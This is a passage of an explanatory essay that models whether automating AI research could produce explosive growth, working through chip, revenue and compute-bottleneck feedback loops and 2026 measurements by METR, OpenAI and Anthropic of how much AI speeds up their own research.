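Jed Harris, the chip expert who disagreed, had worked at Intel. In comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead, because engineers simulate each chip before making it. He was much less sure about manufacturing methods, which set how many components fit on a chip, because they depend on physical experiments, many of which would go no faster. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't known how heavily chipmakers relied on physics simulations.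 Harris's distinction also applies to an AI that designs chips, which could think and run simulations much faster but still have to wait for manufacturing.

| Model | What improves computers | What machines do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, main version | The passage of time | Any worker's job, but with no effect on Moore's Law | Output doubles every 18 months |
| Hanson, with experience | Output and the use of computers | Any worker's job | Accelerates once human labour's exponent falls to 0.24 |
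| Yudkowsky | The researchers' thinking time | Research on chips | Infinite speed after 26 months |

Hanson models machines that outnumber people, and Yudkowsky models machines that think faster than people. Neither models smarter machines, and Yudkowsky himself said that considering merely faster minds leaves out the interesting part of the problem. On hardware, the two models differ mainly in whether the machines' work contributes to further progress in chips.

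### Three loops through the physical world

Recent models keep that feedback and split it into separate loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design better chips, which existing factories make, and these chips run more or better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI helps build more factories and the machinery inside them. In the revenue loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips.

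These loops run at very different speeds. A new chip usually takes more than a year to get from design to mass production. A new factory takes several years, and its equipment comes from suppliers who need factories of their own. Revenue can buy more chips within months if chips are available, but once the existing factories are full, extra money mostly raises prices until new ones open. A software improvement can reach the next model in the time it takes to train that model, currently about three months or more.

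These delays limit growth even when each round of investment yields a large return. Suppose a round of factory building takes three years and doubles the supply of chips. Supply then grows by 26 per cent a year. If the next round triples supply, the rate rises to 44 per cent, but this acceleration takes six years to observe. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

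### When several loops feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in one model. Research in each field can help research in the others, and higher output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

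The exact condition uses a matrix, a table of numbers with one row and one column for each thing that accumulates, such as software, chip technology or the stock of chips. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly gain in the row's item rises when the column's item is 1 per cent better or more plentiful. Growth accelerates by itself if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is greater than 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged.

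An example with two fields makes this clearer. The numbers are invented.

| | If software improves by 1 per cent | If chips improve by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software rises by | 0.8 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Yearly gain in chip technology rises by | 0.4 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. If software and chips both improve by 1 per cent, however, the yearly gain in software rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent, and the gain in chip technology by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 per cent. The gains outpace the improvements that caused them, so both growth rates rise. The largest eigenvalue, m, is 1.1, which we can confirm by solving

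(m − 0.8)(m − 0.7) = 0.3 × 0.4

When neither of two fields accelerates alone, the pair still accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4) and the shortfalls to 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3), so the pair accelerates. If better software did much less for chip research, with a cross-effect of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the cross-effects would multiply to only 0.03, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.93, and growth would slow. A one-way link is never enough, because one cross-effect is then zero and so is the product.

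An eigenvalue of 1.1 also implies a gradual explosion. Each joint doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, the singularity is about 30 years away. The eigenvalue does not account for delays, so a loop that takes three months can have the same eigenvalue as one that takes three years.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and just 5 per cent automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as further tasks were automated quickly enough. Hanson's variant had a similarly low requirement, 4 per cent of human labour's contribution. In both models, many modest feedbacks add up to nearly the threshold, so a little automation can push the total over it. This makes an explosion easier to reach in the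 models, but modest errors in several feedbacks could also add up to a wrong result.

### Adding revenue to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition, for an AI company or a whole economy, as three terms that must add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop, for which their figures gave 0.56, or 0.19 if a fourfold productivity gain applies only to labour. In the second and third, better AI raises revenue, which buys computing for training in one case and for research that improves the software in the other. They do not estimate these last two terms, but the figures they collect allow a rough estimate.

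AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If capability rises by about 16 ECI points a year and accounts for all of that growth, each point adds about 7 per cent to revenue. At a slope of 6.5 points per log unit of training compute, the second term is 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.45. If two thirds of research spending goes on computing and the return to research is 1, the third term adds two thirds of 0.45, or 0.3.

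| Term | If the fourfold gain applies to all research | If it applies only to labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software loop | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Revenue that buys training compute | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Revenue that buys research compute | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.31 | 0.94 |

Revenue therefore matters as much as software here, and it could push a company past a threshold that its software loop alone would not reach. The total is probably too high, because much of the growth in revenue came from customers adopting AI they could already have used, and would have happened even with less progress. With the lower slope of 4 and nothing else changed, the totals fall to about 0.8 and 0.6. The formula also assumes that computing accumulates in proportion to revenue. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, investors pay for most of AI companies' spending, so the money depends on what investors expect as well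 as on what customers buy.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Hardware also limits the software loop, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

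In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this limit is by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing in AI research. Researchers might replace some experiments with careful thought, by choosing the promising ones or designing smaller tests. As with Tadepalli's tasks, a σ below 1 would cap research effort.

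If AI can do all the thinking and the stock of chips stays fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion in software |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (thinking's share of research spending) > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

If thinking accounts for a third of spending, the middle row requires r to exceed 3. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed team of humans set off an explosion without AI. But a σ below 1 can still allow a large one-time gain. With the same one-third share, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and by 38 if σ is 0.9.

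They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing from rental rates for graphics processors. They then used the way companies respond to prices:

ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

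When computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour, σ is 2 if companies respond by using four times as much computing per worker, and 0 if they don't change the mix. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and computing would be good substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current models, it needs more compute as those models grow, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinkers add nothing without extra experiments.

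The same facts can produce both answers. In an invented example, wages double while the price of computing falls to a quarter, so labour becomes eight times as expensive relative to computing. Companies respond by using 64 times as much computing per worker, and since 64 is 8 squared, σ is 2. Over the same period, the computing needed for the best models also grows 64-fold. A full-size experiment therefore costs 16 times as much, or eight times as much relative to wages. Companies still run as many of these experiments per worker as before, so σ is zero when measured in experiments.

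It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The later figure for OpenAI suggests that research compute was closer to nine times the compute of final runs. A different ratio would not be a problem if it were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. The first version fits poorly too. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed it completely.

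Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought report that experiments need less compute as software improves. If a new method trains a model of a given capability with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that capability. Thinkers and experiments then both double with each doubling of software, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and the condition returns to r > 1 whatever the value of σ.

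The reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, rather than needing experiments that keep up with the best models. Better algorithms make a leading training run and an experiment more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu note. A laboratory gains little from running hundreds of times as many experiments on models like GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that some of the best ideas help only at large scale favours the pessimistic view.

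Better judgement could also relax the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a researcher who can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. They hold this skill constant, which assumes AI is no better at it than people. An AI that could learn as much from experiments a tenth as large would have the same effect as ten times the research compute. Yudkowsky expected this sort of gain from better minds.

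Cunningham and colleagues suggest that recent designs may favour large machines because developers expected larger machines every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for designs that suit the chips they had. Estimates based on past progress may therefore overstate how much software progress depends on hardware growth.

A direct experiment would give better evidence than any of these arguments. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, possibly with AI agents as the labour. They also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both would double research effort and thinking has a one-third share, an estimated gain of 26 per cent from doubling researchers alone would imply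 that σ is 1. An estimated gain near zero would suggest a serious bottleneck.

### How long the hardware can keep growing

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Under Hanson's version of Moore's Law, a fixed budget buys only 1.4 times as much computing each year. If prices still fell at that rate, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to supply the rest. Most of the recent growth would then have come from higher spending rather than better chips.

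Training compute for notable models has grown even faster, at more than fourfold a year, but it cannot outgrow the total supply of chips forever. Laboratories could devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs, which used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's in 2024, but that would leave less for experiments.

Electricity is one limit on further growth. If chips do 40 per cent more work per unit of energy each year while capacity grows 3.3-fold, their power use rises about 2.4-fold a year, or more than 70-fold in five years. The number of chips can grow that fast for a while, but power stations and grid connections take years to build. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion.

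Money is the other limit. AI companies' revenue is tripling every year, so they could in principle pay for spending that grows 2.3-fold a year, and investors can cover the gap until revenue catches up. But if an industry's spending starts at 1 per cent of world output and grows at that rate, it will exceed all of today's output in under six years. Basil Halperin, an economist who worked on both the eigenvalue model and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, calls this "running out of GDP".

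Whether AI can avoid it depends on how much AI enlarges the economy, and the evidence so far suggests a small effect. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If capability keeps rising by 16 ECI points a year, that is less than 0.02 per cent of output per point, which reduces the revenue term from 0.45 to about 0.001 for the economy as a whole. The executives may be underestimating AI's future effect. But a company can triple its revenue every year by taking a larger share of existing spending, which the whole economy cannot do. As AI companies come to account for more of the economy, their revenue loop will weaken towards the economy-wide figure, unless AI is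 by then raising total output much faster than these executives expect.

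## What AI companies and evaluators have measured

Most estimates so far of how much AI helps AI research rest on staff surveys. Better evidence appeared in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own research and METR examined Anthropic's internal data.

### Two years of progress in one

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

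The main measurement, by METR, uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same scores in other ways, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. An earlier estimate in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including these models matters because the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady rate.

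A rise in the index reflects every part of the research process, so it does not show which elasticity changed. But METR found that training compute did not start growing faster, which allows a rough breakdown. Suppose that compute and software each used to supply 50 units of progress a year. If the total doubles to 200 and compute still supplies 50, software now supplies 150, three times as much as before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or 80 of the extra 100 units. Without AI, software would have supplied 70, so AI has roughly doubled the pace of software progress.

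Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR interviewed about 15 staff members and saw internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on agents. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

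Anthropic's private estimates had already been less reassuring than its public ones. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report with a central estimate just below a doubling. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

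The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. METR adds that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would exaggerate the later change. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

### How many agents, and what they are worth

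The number of copies is the easiest quantity to count. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by October, OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

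An agent's workday is worth much less than a person's. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents add two thirds of a person's work for each researcher. Each agent's workday then contributes about 12 per cent as much as a person's.

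The same answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents raise total research effort. If the elasticity of research effort is one third for labour and two thirds for computing, as in earlier calculations, losing 40 per cent of the staff lowers research effort by 16 per cent, and losing 30 per cent of the computing lowers it by 21 per cent. Agents would have to raise research effort by 19 per cent to offset the first loss and by 27 per cent to offset the second. The two answers agree fairly well, though both are guesses about a situation the staff have not faced.

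These gains are far smaller than the doubling of software progress that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. OpenAI's version of the ECI also suggests a small gain. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic may get more help from AI than OpenAI does. Alternatively, OpenAI's staff may have undervalued the agents in their answers because they were reluctant to lose colleagues for reasons unrelated to the next three months' output.

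### Which tasks AI can do

Success rates help estimate another quantity, the share of research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

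We can convert these rates into time horizons by fitting the usual S-shaped curve to each month's two points, taking three and six hours as typical task lengths. The 50 per cent horizon is then about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. On its own test tasks, METR found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Our estimate is crude because it uses only two points per month, and it may miss some progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve. But the gap between it and METR's figures is large enough to cast doubt on any calculation of the automated share of research based directly on METR's horizons.

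Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 72 per cent at answering technical questions, but only 29 per cent at building environments for training and testing models and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

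Anthropic has published a single figure for the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and report that the share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may rate too generously. If AI could do only 26 per cent of tasks, research effort could rise at most 2.2-fold under Tadepalli's formula, however many copies of Claude Anthropic ran. The true limit is probably higher, because AI also helps with much of the work that people still lead.

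Choosing what to work on may be among the last research tasks that AI takes over. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025, which were no better than the researchers. Better judgement can save months of work, so this result bears on how research effort responds to capability. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning decisions were, and a model could win most comparisons by small margins while making the worse decision in the few cases that matter most.

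OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking promising research directions. Those working on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

### Why code and self-reports overstate research

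Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. This measures speed at one task. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time on each project and AI makes it eight times as fast, each project takes 56 per cent as long and the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many. If the amount of code still rises eightfold, each project must contain 4.5 times as much code. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as additional tests, but some is wordier code or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

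Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided that each line of code is as useful and concise as before (Kwa 2026). That condition probably doesn't hold, because agents tend to write longer code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Self-reports give even larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a gain for the company. Even if the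 figure were accurate, a 12-fold gain in staff productivity would raise research effort 2.3-fold, because labour's share is one-third.

When people estimate how much AI speeds them up, they also tend to count work they would not have done without it. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of technical workers. For example, a researcher might spend four hours on core work without AI and four hours using AI to make charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 44 hours without AI instead of eight, so the researcher reports a speed-up of 5.5 times. But if the charts are worth only as much as six hours of core work, the day's output is worth ten hours of core work instead of eight, a gain of 25 per cent.

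Survey design can add to the error. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers.

Controlled trials avoid these problems but may instead underestimate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 software developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, some developers and tasks dropped out. The missing cases may be the ones where AI helps most, because people dislike doing such work without it.

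### Telling a speed-up from a loop

Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 ECI points a year until a new agent doubles the pace to 20. After that, the agent's help might stay the same, or every further 20 points might improve the models enough to double the pace again.

| ECI points gained since the new agent | Months, if the pace doubles once | Months, if every 20 points double it again |
|---|---|---|
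| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 | 24 | 18 |
| 60 | 36 | 21 |
| 80 | 48 | 22.5 |

A one-off gain and a loop are identical for the first year. Anthropic's acceleration began about a year before METR's report, so the finding that its progress has doubled is consistent with both. A one-off gain could even resemble a loop for a while, because staff take time to adopt a new tool and the pace keeps rising as more of them use it.

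To be self-sustaining, acceleration must also continue when staff and hardware are held constant, and companies have held neither constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate in 2026 was 1.8 times that of 2024. In Jones's equation, the long-run growth rate of software is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. If effort had grown in line with revenue, software progress would eventually have become 1.8 times as fast without any feedback from AI. Revenue is only a loose guide to research effort, and faster growth in effort would take time to have its full effect, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much acceleration more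 spending alone might produce.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but this difficulty remains because companies can get more help from AI by running more of it. OpenAI's agent time per researcher rose 11-fold. On a fixed stock of chips, that would have required either models that need much less computing to run or large cuts to other work. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company notes that its available computing had grown significantly too.

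New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures since 2023, and the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR thinks that causes other than help from AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold allows a rough check. With λ and β both at 1, AI's doubling of software progress at Anthropic would meet the threshold only if the doubling had taken place over about five ECI points, or roughly four months at recent rates. If it was spread over 16 points, the product is about 0.3, well below the 1 needed. AI's help has probably built up over most of a year or longer, so the average response falls short, though the latest models could still be above the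 threshold.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

A period without growth in hardware would be a better test, but such periods are hard to find. In August, new security rules at OpenAI cut the processors assigned to training experiments on its Astra-class models by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of the cut by moving to other models.

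### The missing figures

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish to replace guesses like these. The main items are below.

| Data requested | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, the numerator of r |
| Research staff by seniority and role | How fast human research effort is growing, part of the denominator of r |
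| Spending on experimental compute, by field and over time | How far a shortage of experiments could hold back AI researchers |
| Spending on running AI for research | How fast the AI workforce is growing, and its weight in research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A second estimate of the growth of research effort |
| Progress by teams with randomly assigned labour and computing | The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments |
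| Current trade-offs between training and running compute | γ, the value of a better model in extra copies |
| Randomised trials of researchers using more capable models | Whether one more ECI point raises research productivity by 15 per cent |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How much AI can discover by itself, and when more spending on it stops helping |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether better software raises capability as much as more hardware does |
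| Revenue and financing costs as capability rises | The strength of the investment loop |

Two of these would help most with the calculations above. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which affects both the return to research and the efficiency condition in Tadepalli's simulations, where it was the largest source of uncertainty. The second is randomised trials, which would measure the response of research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence. A company could run a trial by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before the others, but it would have to measure the teams' research results rather than their code.

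Anthropic showed METR data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on agents, so at least one company already collects much of the data on the list. Anthropic considers the most informative figures too useful to competitors to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors, who could then estimate the strength of the loop without giving rivals the data.
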